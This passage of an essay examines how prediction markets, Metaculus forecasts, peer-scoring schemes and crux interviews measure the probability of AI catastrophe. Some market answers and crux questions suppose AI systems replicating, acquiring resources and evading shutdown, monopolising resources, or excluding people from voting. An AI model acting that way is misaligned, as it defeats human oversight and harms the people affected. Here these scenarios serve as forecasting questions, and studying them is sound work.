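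In Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, also by Yudkowsky, traders bet on why AGI turned out well, assuming that it did. In March 2026 the market had 559 traders and a closing date of 2200. The leading answer, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. Ordinary alignment work proving easier than Yudkowsky expects was at 15%, and getting AI systems to do the alignment research was at 13%.

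These percentages are shares of the good outcomes only, so a trader who gives AGI a 1% chance of ending well could accept all of them. Yudkowsky also warned that he had split the good outcomes into 15 and left the bad ones whole, which tends to make the good ones seem more probable. He illustrated this with a joke answer, which was trading at 3%, in which reality "is very impressed" by a long list of good outcomes and makes them more probable.

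Settlement would also be difficult. An outcome counts as okay only if no existing human dies or suffers another awful fate and the future achieves at least 20% of its maximum possible value. Nobody knows how to measure that fraction, and most traders will be dead by 2200.

Users wrote the answers themselves in another version of *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, which had 349 traders. The top answer, at 15%, was "we create a truth economy", with a link to another Manifold market on that idea. The second, at 14%, was "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", and the third, at 12%, was an insult to Yudkowsky's reasoning. These prices are unlikely to reflect careful forecasts. Some traders were advertising or joking, and nobody else stood to gain enough to push the prices back down. Manifold also runs a copy of *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* that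 lets people bet against individual answers. That makes it easier to correct a silly price, but anyone who does so may still have to wait until 2200 to be paid.

### How AI would do it, and what people will say about it

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several markets that assume an AI catastrophe has already happened. In the busiest, traders bet on how AI will kill everyone, if it does. The leading answer was that AI gradually monopolises resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic. Every answer requires everyone to die, so none can pay a living person, and a profit-seeker has no reason to prefer one over another. A commenter called such markets "mana-weighted polls" and advised caution in interpreting them.

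Kendiukhov also made markets on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50%, or more than 90%, sure that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. People can check what he has written, and winners would have some time to use their mana. But the price measures how likely he is to make the claim publicly, which depends on his temperament and his view of publicity as well as his credence. In Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, the creator promised to settle at their own P(doom) at the start of that year. Seven traders had taken the price to 95%. They were guessing the opinion of the creator, who could settle the market at any value.

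A market on many people's opinions is harder for one person to control. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders bet on whether the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI will have a median above 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run effect. In May 2026 the price was 69%, with 49 traders. This market can settle properly, but it settles on survey answers, not on whether a catastrophe happens. Because so many respondents choose exactly 5%, a small shift in opinion or a change in who replies could push the median above 5%.

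### Prices that contradict one another

A catastrophe that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the higher death toll can't be more probable than the lower one. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck made a series of markets on how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029. In early 2025, the price was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

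Anyone could have profited from this by buying YES on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 and NO on 10,000 deaths for 0.44. At least one of the two shares must pay 1, so spending 0.99 guaranteed a profit, but only about 1% over nearly four years. In such a small market, the trader's own purchases would probably have closed the gap before they had bought much. When few people trade, the price in each market mostly reflects the opinion of whoever traded last, and nobody can earn enough to make it worth keeping the markets consistent.

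One trader can move these prices a long way. In an early copy of Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, eight people had traded and OpenAI's price was 24%. By May 2026, the market had nine traders and OpenAI was at 48%, although only another 50 of the 1,000 mana that a new user starts with had changed hands. Anthropic led both times at 55%. The prices could add up to well over 100%, as they did, because the rules allow more than one organisation to be responsible.

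More traders don't guarantee consistent prices. The user jack noticed that the market on extinction from any cause before 2030 was trading below another user's market on extinction from AI alone. They blamed the inconsistency on the appeal of a specific story and the lack of any incentive to be accurate about extinction.

Markets on AI-caused deaths short of extinction have a related problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had seven traders and a price of 5%. Yudkowsky commented that in most worlds where this happens, AI kills everyone, so the market covers only the unlikely case in which hundreds of millions die and Manifold still settles bets. Someone with a P(doom) of 90% could therefore sell at 5%.

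### Metaculus: points instead of money

Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, enter probabilities instead of trading shares. The site combines the probabilities into one figure and awards points under a proper scoring rule after a question settles. Forecasters don't have to tie up money, so they can answer a question about 2100 without giving up the chance to answer others. This removes the distortion caused by waiting. Each forecaster also has about the same influence, however many points they have, so a rich enthusiast can't raise the combined figure by spending more.

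Points don't help with extinction itself, because a forecast of 0% still gets the best recorded score. The points for a question about 2100 will arrive after most forecasters are dead, so in practice they must give forecasters little incentive to say 0%, and just as little to be accurate. Forecasters may answer carefully out of habit or pride, but the result is closer to a survey of practised forecasters than to a scored forecast.

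The Metaculus figures are much lower than Manifold's.

| Question | Site | Probability | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| AI causes extinction or similar (one of five futures) | Manifold | 9% | 55 | August 2025 |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people before 2100 | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |
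| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | Metaculus | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |

The last two rows come from *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, which will_aldred posted in 2024, and *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima posted in 2017. Their forecasts are hard to reconcile. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive well before 2100, a 2% chance of extinction within five years of it implies at least about a 2% chance by 2100, before counting other causes. Rounding could explain part of the gap, and the two questions attracted different forecasters.

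Older figures differed by more. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares a Metaculus forecast of 0.3% for extinction by 2100 with an implied 12.16% for a fall of more than 95% in the world's population. Both can be right only if about 2.5% of such collapses end in extinction. But in November 2025, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, a fall of roughly 95%.

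jack ran into the same problem by multiplying forecasts together. Metaculus users then gave 50% to an early form of AGI by the start of 2027, 48% to superintelligence within three years of it, and 50% to that transition going badly. They also gave 75% to an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people if it killed 10%, and 40% to extinction after a fall that large. The product is 3.6% by about 2030, while the direct question gave 1.4% by 2100. The parts don't fit together exactly, and jack warned against taking the product seriously. On a market with real stakes and early settlement, someone could make money from such a gap. Metaculus offers no way to trade one forecast against another, so contradictions can last for years.

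### Reading P(doom) from a market on an AI moratorium

Kendiukhov has another market on whether governments will agree to an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033. This market looks more promising, because people would be alive to collect if the moratorium happened. A pessimist might even prefer it to other bets, since she would win in a world where she expects to live long enough to spend the money. Some people have suggested for this reason that those who fear AI should bet on protective laws.

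Traders' estimates of extinction risk affect the market price, but nobody can recover those estimates from the price alone. Suppose a trader gives a moratorium a 10% chance, and puts the risk of extinction before settlement at 2% with a moratorium and 30% without one. She can collect only if humanity survives, so she considers only the worlds where it does. The probability of survival with a moratorium is 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the probability of survival without one is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Given survival, the chance of a moratorium is therefore 0.098/0.728, so she would pay up to 13.5% of the payout for a share that pays if there is a moratorium, ignoring the cost of waiting. Another trader who thinks AI is harmless but gives a moratorium a 13.5% chance would pay the same. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* makes the general point that any event more likely in worlds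 that avoid extinction may trade too high.

To work out the first trader's P(doom), an observer would need to know that her credence in a moratorium was 10%. If she were willing to share that, the observer could ask for her P(doom) directly. Changes in the price are no easier to interpret. A frightening accident could make both a moratorium and extinction more likely, while a treaty signed for commercial reasons would raise the price and might lower the risk. The price could also fall because AI progress had stalled and governments no longer saw a need for a moratorium.

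## Scoring people against one another's answers

In an extinction market, a trader who bets on extinction can never collect. Peer scoring instead pays people soon after they answer, by an amount that depends on how their answers compare with other people's. They can spend the money whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so it doesn't matter who survives, how distant the deadline is or what a dollar will be worth by then. But the organiser never finds out who was right, so the payment rule has to reward honest answers without using the outcome.

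### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule rewards people when their answers match. In 2004 the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a game where two strangers saw the same picture and scored by typing the same label. The game produced useful labels cheaply, but it gave players no reason to share specialist knowledge. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 peer-scoring schemes, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she expects her partner to type that.

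When people are rewarded for matching each other's answers, someone with a P(doom) of 40% who expects a stranger to say 10% would do best to say 10% herself. Two people who had never thought about AI could win just as easily by naming a number they had both seen in the news.

Paying people for agreement can reward false reports even when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a group of researchers all start with a 10% credence that alignment is hard, and each then runs private tests on advanced AI systems. If alignment is hard, 80% of them will get alarming results, and if it is easy, 20% will. Elena gets alarming results, which had an overall chance of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, so by Bayes' rule her credence that alignment is hard rises to 0.08/0.26, or 30.8%. The chance that a randomly chosen colleague also got alarming results is 0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2, or 38%, which leaves a 62% chance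 that the colleague's results were reassuring. If the organiser pays for matching reports and her colleagues report honestly, Elena can therefore expect to earn more by saying that her results were reassuring.

### Peer prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser found a way to pay people for telling the truth, with product reviews and academic refereeing in mind. Each person reports only what she saw. The organiser works out what her report implies about a colleague's report, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that implied forecast against what the colleague actually reports.

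If Elena reports alarming results, the organiser treats this as a 38% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will report alarming results too. If she reports reassuring results, the implied forecast is 22%, which is what someone with reassuring results would believe. Her true probability is 38%, provided her colleagues are honest. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is therefore 0.237 if she tells the truth and 0.265 if she lies. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying while everyone else is honest.

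To calculate these scores, the organiser has to know the 10%, the 80% and the 20%, and everyone has to agree on them, but researchers who study AI catastrophe don't agree on such numbers. Suppose Felix starts out 50% confident that alignment is hard and then gets reassuring results. He now thinks there is a 32% chance that a colleague will report alarming ones. The organiser would treat an honest report from Felix as a forecast of 22% and a false report as a forecast of 38%. Since 38% is closer to 32%, Felix expects a better score if he lies.

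Even people who share a starting point can score better by all giving the same answer than by answering honestly. If every researcher reports reassuring results regardless of what she found, the organiser scores a forecast of 22% against an event that never happens. Everyone then gets a Brier score of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when everyone is honest.

In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on people recruited online. They used a repeated game with two possible observations and two possible reports, and showed players the payments for each combination. Players soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a control group on a flat fee reported more honestly. Lehmann notes that coordination was easy because people played many rounds. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. A forecaster has to do research before she has anything to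 report, and a flat fee gives her no reason to do it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a scheme in 2004 that doesn't require the organiser to know where people started. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer. The score for choosing an answer is

ln(actual share choosing it / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

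An answer scores above zero if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that a larger share of people chose it than the group predicted. The group's prediction is the geometric mean of the individual predictions, which for n predictions is the nth root of their product. A second score rewards each person for predicting the shares accurately. It is the sum of x·ln(y/x) over all the answers, where x is an answer's actual share and y is the person's prediction of it. Its maximum is zero, which a person reaches when all their predictions are correct.

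People tend to expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. Elena's alarming results lead her to raise her estimate of how many researchers are alarmed, and she knows that colleagues with reassuring results will give lower estimates. The table shows what each answer would score in a large group of honest researchers.

| Answer | Score if alignment is hard | Score if alignment is easy | Elena's expected score |
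|---|---|---|---|
| "Alarming" | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| "Reassuring" | −1.17 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

The top left figure, for example, is ln(0.80/0.343), because 80% of the group would give that answer and the geometric mean of their predictions would be 34.3%. Elena again does best by telling the truth, and the organiser didn't need to know any of the probabilities she used.

Her colleagues still have to share her starting point. Lehmann cites forecasting data in which starting points clearly differ. The scheme also needs a large group and a fixed set of answers, so a question about P(doom) would have to offer bands such as "under 1%" and "1% to 10%".

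Scoring long-range forecasts by band can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues (2019) asked experts to place future energy prices in one of seven bands. For Australian oil prices, experts who predicted a rise of 11–25%, or of 51% or more, would have scored well, but those who predicted 26–50% would have scored below zero. A forecast between two good ones should not score worse than both. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the scheme's assumptions did not hold.

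Most experiments on the truth serum have tested the effect of telling people that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical. With this promise they said 47%, close to the 44% that another group gave when the donations were real. Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect in a vote on donating to a public good. Support was 81% when the vote was hypothetical, 66% with the promise and 40% when the money was real.

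Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it would work just as well if the experimenters computed no scores. The promise that honesty earns the most is also not quite true, since it holds only if other people are honest too. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people saw their scores after each question without any such promise. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so the scores themselves may have some effect. But these people already knew the true answer and only had to admit it, whereas someone asked for her P(doom) may have no considered answer until she thinks it through.

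### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tried to pay people for careful research in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits forecasters with good records on ordinary questions, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between each forecaster's prediction and that median. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question properly and reach the best available answer, her best strategy is to do the same.

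In a simplified version of their model, a forecaster has a credence t and expects the other team's median to be m. Stating f costs her a·(f − t)², because she cares about the truth, and b·(f − m)² in lost prize money. Her best answer is

f = (a·t + b·m)/(a + b).

In the full model, everyone starts with no opinion and receives independent, unbiased evidence. A forecaster's best guess about the other team's answer, m, therefore equals her best guess about the truth, t, and she states t. But suppose Elena puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%, expects the other team to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. She will state (0.30 + 4 × 0.05)/5, or 10%.

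Forecasters may also settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on giving the same answer, all three answers are equilibria. The two low-effort equilibria disappear if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the modelling, and expects anyone who does it to get 500 million. The other two must then do the work to match her.

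Karger and colleagues ran the best test of any of these schemes, comparing reciprocal scoring with scoring by real outcomes. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. Participants gave a best guess and a range for each. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed to be closest to the real outcomes, and another to be closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

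The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Basis for the prizes | People | Error of best guesses | Error including the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
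| Superforecasters, scored on real outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved best guesses almost as much as scoring by real outcomes did. When the ranges were included with the best guesses, the improvement was about two-thirds as large, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03). The median time spent on the survey was 44 minutes in the reciprocal group, 41 in the group scored on outcomes and 37 in the control group.

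These are good results, but the test conditions were favourable. Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters rather than another group like their own. They had good reason to think the panel would be close to the truth, so predicting its answers was nearly the same task as predicting the outcomes. No panel has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. The quantities in the test also had histories that participants could look up, and the outcomes were less than four weeks away.

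Atanasov and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from rarer events. They studied forecasts of low-probability events using a related method, which scores people against a combination of other people's forecasts. This method improved accuracy over simply asking people for their forecasts, by about as much as the Brier score did.

Karger and colleagues' second study used two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters, who predicted each other's answers for two weeks in the summer of 2020. The questions covered total Covid deaths in the United States, both overall and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate. Nobody could settle most of these questions, because at most one of the policy scenarios could actually happen. The teams still ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

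The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The official count for 2020 was at least within the range the forecasters thought plausible. The teams had relied on the same published models and news reports, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

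In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%.

### Self-resolving markets

A market can also use a later forecast in place of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people state probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. After each report, there is a small, fixed chance that the organiser closes the market, and the last report becomes the reference. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the market towards the reference or loses money for moving it away.

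The organiser measures closeness with cross-entropy, which works like the logarithmic score except that the reference probability replaces the outcome. A report of q scores r·ln q + (1 − r)·ln(1 − q) against a reference of r. The organiser pays each person her score minus the score of the report before hers.

Suppose a market on AI catastrophe opens at 10%, Elena is the first trader and states 30%, and the final report is also 30%.

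- A report of 10% scores 0.3·ln 0.1 + 0.7·ln 0.9 = −0.765.
- A report of 30% scores 0.3·ln 0.3 + 0.7·ln 0.7 = −0.611.

Elena earns the difference, 0.154, or $15.40 if the organiser pays $100 per point. If the final report had been 10%, she would have lost 0.116.

Elena does best by reporting the probability she expects the market to end on. If everyone shares a starting point and reasons correctly, that is her own credence. The last trader will know everything Elena's report reveals, plus whatever later traders have learned, and Elena can't predict whether that new evidence will raise or lower the final probability.

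A trader might instead try to mislead the last trader. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 50% in which the first trader's evidence could have been nearly conclusive but is almost worthless, and moves her only to 49%. The only trader after her knows very little. If she reports 49%, she scores −0.693. If she reports 99%, the next trader believes her and also says about 99%, and she scores about −0.055. She benefits because traders score better when they agree on a confident forecast than when they agree on even odds.

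Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by scoring people only against a reference at least k reports later, by which time other people's evidence should have outweighed any lie. Whatever Elena reports, her expectation of the final report can differ from her true credence by at most

¼·((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η))·(1 − δ)^k.

Here η is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence a trader might receive, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence would look whether the claim was true or false. Suppose 80% of traders would get alarming evidence if a catastrophe was coming, and 20% if it wasn't. Then η is 0.2, 1 − δ is 0.8, and 21 later traders are enough to keep the difference below one percentage point. With weaker evidence, where the percentages are 60% and 40%, the formula gives 149 traders. Both figures assume that each trader brings independent evidence, and a hundred people who have read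 the same essay about AI risk bring little more evidence than one of them would.

Random closing keeps traders from knowing who will be last. If the organiser uses k = 21 and closes the market with probability 1% after each report, the market will receive 100 reports on average, and each trader will have a 19% chance of getting the flat fee.

If every later trader copies Elena's 30%, the final report is 30% and Elena still earns 0.154. The traders who copied her earn only the flat fees, because they didn't move the market, but none of them could do better alone. A trader who honestly states 20% when the final report will be 30% loses 0.028. After a hundred reports the market would show 30%, although 99 of them contained no information. If Elena knew that everyone would copy her, she could earn 1.76 by saying 90%.

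Srinivasan and colleagues think copying is less plausible than honesty because informed traders earn more when everyone is honest. They assume that people already have their evidence. If gathering evidence takes a week and earns a few dollars, people may prefer to copy. The paper lists accounting for people's effort as a problem for future work.

Experimenters have tried only simpler versions, in which people trade shares that pay the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) asked online participants to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and found these markets as accurate as ordinary ones. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed how the two kinds of market differed. Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three such designs with an ordinary market, using 78 people. The ordinary market did slightly better, but on yes-or-no questions none of the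 three beat chance. Neither experiment tested the scoring rule or the flat fees that are supposed to reward honesty.

### Using peer scores for AI catastrophe

Peer scores can't detect an error that everyone shares. Reciprocal scoring, for example, depends only on the distances between forecasts, so adding 20 percentage points to every forecast would leave every prize the same. If the schemes work as intended, an organiser can conclude that people thought carefully and reported what they believed, but not that their beliefs are true. Forecasters of extinction can't discover afterwards that they were too optimistic, as the Covid teams could. Those who follow AI safety also read many of the same essays and surveys, so a shared mistake is a serious possibility.

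**Copying a familiar number.** The surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts have made 5% a well-known answer. If all the forecasters in a reciprocal scoring exercise said 5% without doing any research, they would all win the full prize. Under the truth serum, however, an answer that everybody gives and everybody predicts scores ln(1/1) = 0, and repeating the last report in a self-resolving market also earns zero. To prevent such copying, reciprocal scoring relies on recruiting people who would be ashamed to do it.

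The people who forecast AI risk are a small community, and many know one another, so they could collude. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team members anonymous, using more than two teams, and scoring people against randomly chosen individuals. These measures make collusion harder, but Lehmann concludes that no peer-scoring scheme can prevent it entirely. Small design changes can also create new ways to collude. For example, if a self-resolving market scored each report against the one an even number of steps later, instead of against the final one, traders could alternate between 0% and 100% and all earn infinite scores.

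**Private information.** A forecaster scored against another team's median should ignore anything that team doesn't know, because it won't affect the median. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. Those odds are reasonable for an obscure article in a foreign language, but no number of outsiders could find an unpublished safety test at an AI company. An employee who had seen alarming results would therefore maximise her prize by forecasting as if she hadn't.

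The same incentive applies to someone who has no private information but reasons better than everyone else. Suppose a self-resolving market stands at 5% and a trader whose credence is 60% reports it. If nobody finds her convincing and the market ends at 5%, she loses 0.70. She can expect to break even only if she thinks the final report will average at least 26%. Even if she is right about AI, she would earn more by reporting whatever she expects the others to conclude. In theory this can't happen, because people who share a starting point and reason correctly would find her report persuasive. But people who have read one another's arguments about AI catastrophe for years still disagree.

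The truth serum can reward people who give a minority answer, if more people give it than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 1% will choose "over 50%" and 3% do, each person who chose it scores ln 3, or 1.10. If only 0.1% choose it, each of them scores ln 0.1, or −2.30, whether or not they are right.

All of these models also assume that forecasters don't care what the organiser does with their answers, but people who state a P(doom) often do. A campaigner may want a high figure to reach legislators, and an employee with shares in an AI company may want a low one. A $100 prize is unlikely to outweigh either motive.

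The schemes may still get people to put in effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked people to work out which of two boxes of marbles an experimenter had chosen. Participants could draw marbles from the chosen box, but had to complete an unpaid task for each draw. Those who bet on the true answer did the most tasks, those whose pay depended on other participants' answers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. People who did more tasks gave more accurate answers.

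Lehmann nevertheless advises against using peer-scoring schemes in science, policy or business yet. When the truth can't be observed, the alternative is to ask people what they think, which often works well. A complicated scheme that participants don't understand could make their answers worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock were more hopeful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it that year. They argued that it would be worth doing even if the gains were modest and extended only one to five years ahead.

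Choice-matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses some real outcomes. Each person chooses a band for her P(doom) and also forecasts something that the organiser can check within a year or so. Part of her pay depends on the accuracy of her own forecast, and part on the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same band. If she expects people who share her P(doom) to make the forecasts closest to her own, she will expect that group to score best, so she should choose her true band.

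A suitable second question is hard to find. In a Warsaw study, participants said what they would pay for solar panels and answered a paired question about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of people in a separate survey thought the two answers would rise together, and 25% thought one would fall as the other rose. For AI catastrophe, the organiser would need a question about the near future to which people with high and low P(doom) expect different answers.

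## Replacing the claim with questions that can be settled

The kind of question that choice-matching requires can also show what would change people's minds. If Hana says her P(doom) would double once AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, others can watch for this and see whether she raises her estimate. Researchers call a question a crux if its answer would greatly change someone's credence in the main claim. People can bet on a crux that settles by 2030 and collect their winnings, but what the answer implies for P(doom) depends on how each person connects the two.

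### What one answer is worth

Suppose Hana's P(doom) is 10%. She gives a 30% chance that an independent evaluator will find these abilities in an AI system by 2030, and says that her P(doom) would then be 20%. Her credence if the evaluator finds nothing follows from those three numbers, because her two possible future credences, weighted by their chances, must average to the present one:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × x = 10%, so x = 4%/0.7, or about 5.7%.

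An interviewer can calculate this figure or ask for it as a check. If Hana says she would stay at 10% without the finding, her answers imply a P(doom) of 13%, so she has to change one of them. If she says 40% with the finding, her answers are inconsistent whatever she says about the other case, since 0.3 × 40% is already 12%. If the finding would raise her P(doom), its absence has to lower it. By the same rule, a sceptic whose P(doom) is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%.

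The Forecasting Research Institute measures a crux by how much its answer should improve a person's logarithmic score on the main question. If new evidence moves her from p to q, she expects to gain

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

by stating q instead of p. For Hana this is 0.044 if the evaluator finds the abilities and 0.012 if not, which averages to 0.022 when weighted by 30% and 70%. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe was coming would be worth 0.325, so the crux gives her about 7% of the most she could learn. Because the measure includes the crux's probability, an alarming event that she thinks almost impossible gets a low value.

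Now add Ivan, whose P(doom) is 1%. He gives the finding a 10% chance and says it would raise his P(doom) to 4%.

| | Hana | Ivan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) now | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Chance of the finding | 30% | 10% | |
| P(doom) with the finding | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| P(doom) without it | 5.7% | 0.7% | 5 points |

Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability for the finding. The institute uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which corresponds to a probability of 18%. The expected gap is then 0.18 × 16 + 0.82 × 5, or about 7 points, so learning the answer would on average remove 2 of the 9 points, or 22% of the disagreement.

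Neither person expects their own probability to change on average. The expected gap shrinks because they disagree about how likely the finding is, and each expects the evidence to change the other's probability. If they had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would have stayed at 9 points. A question can therefore be expected to bring people closer only if they disagree about the crux as well as the main claim.

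### Interviewing experts to find cruxes

Somebody has to think of a crux before experts can state probabilities for it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records on short-run questions. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. She then thought of events by 2030 that would change this figure a lot, picked one she considered at least 10% likely, and gave her new figure assuming it had happened. She repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had occurred. This produced a conditional tree, a chain of events with a revised probability at each step. Interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone who supplied one of the most valuable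 questions.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each of the 13 that the researchers had kept. Software checked whether their answers were coherent and prompted them to revise any that weren't.

The most informative question, worth 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would exclude a sizeable part of some country's population from ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of people for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting. The same eight people rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, none of which exceeded 0.3%. Among questions that settle by 2030, the ones from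 the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

The comparison favoured the interview questions, since people on forecasting sites pick questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. It does show that a smaller share of the sites' AI questions were about harm from AI, 7% compared with 20% in the interviews. Nearly half were about how fast AI is advancing, compared with 36% in the interviews. But the ratings come from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about extinction, and even their best question would leave about 94% of their uncertainty. The experts, who rated fewer questions each, seemed to care more about whether AI was aligned and less about specific harms.

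### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Those superforecasters had already spent April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration run by the institute, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, recruited through recommendations that began with staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

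The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met an opponent on a video call every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four fuller questions, some of which overlapped.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median answer rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not to anything a sceptic had said. GPT-4 had come out weeks before the project began.

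The table shows some of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's would be.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' P(doom) if yes / no | Concerned P(doom) if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% |
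| Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
| Two major powers declare war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| AI is more accurate than a team of superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 26% / 21% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% / 24% |

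The evaluator's finding was the crux that did most to bring the groups together. Its effect was typical for a pair made up of a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake started at 0.2% and would move to 0.22% with the finding, or to just under 0.2% without it. Yael started at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% with the finding, or to 19.4% without it. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. By the institute's logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Averaging the gaps in percentage points, as for Hana and Ivan, gives a reduction of a little under 5%, or about one point out of 22.7.

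Most of that expected agreement would come from Yael becoming less worried if the finding did not happen. If it did happen, the two would end up further apart. The sceptics as a group would then raise their median tenfold, to 1%, but they considered the finding so unlikely that the increase hardly affects the average.

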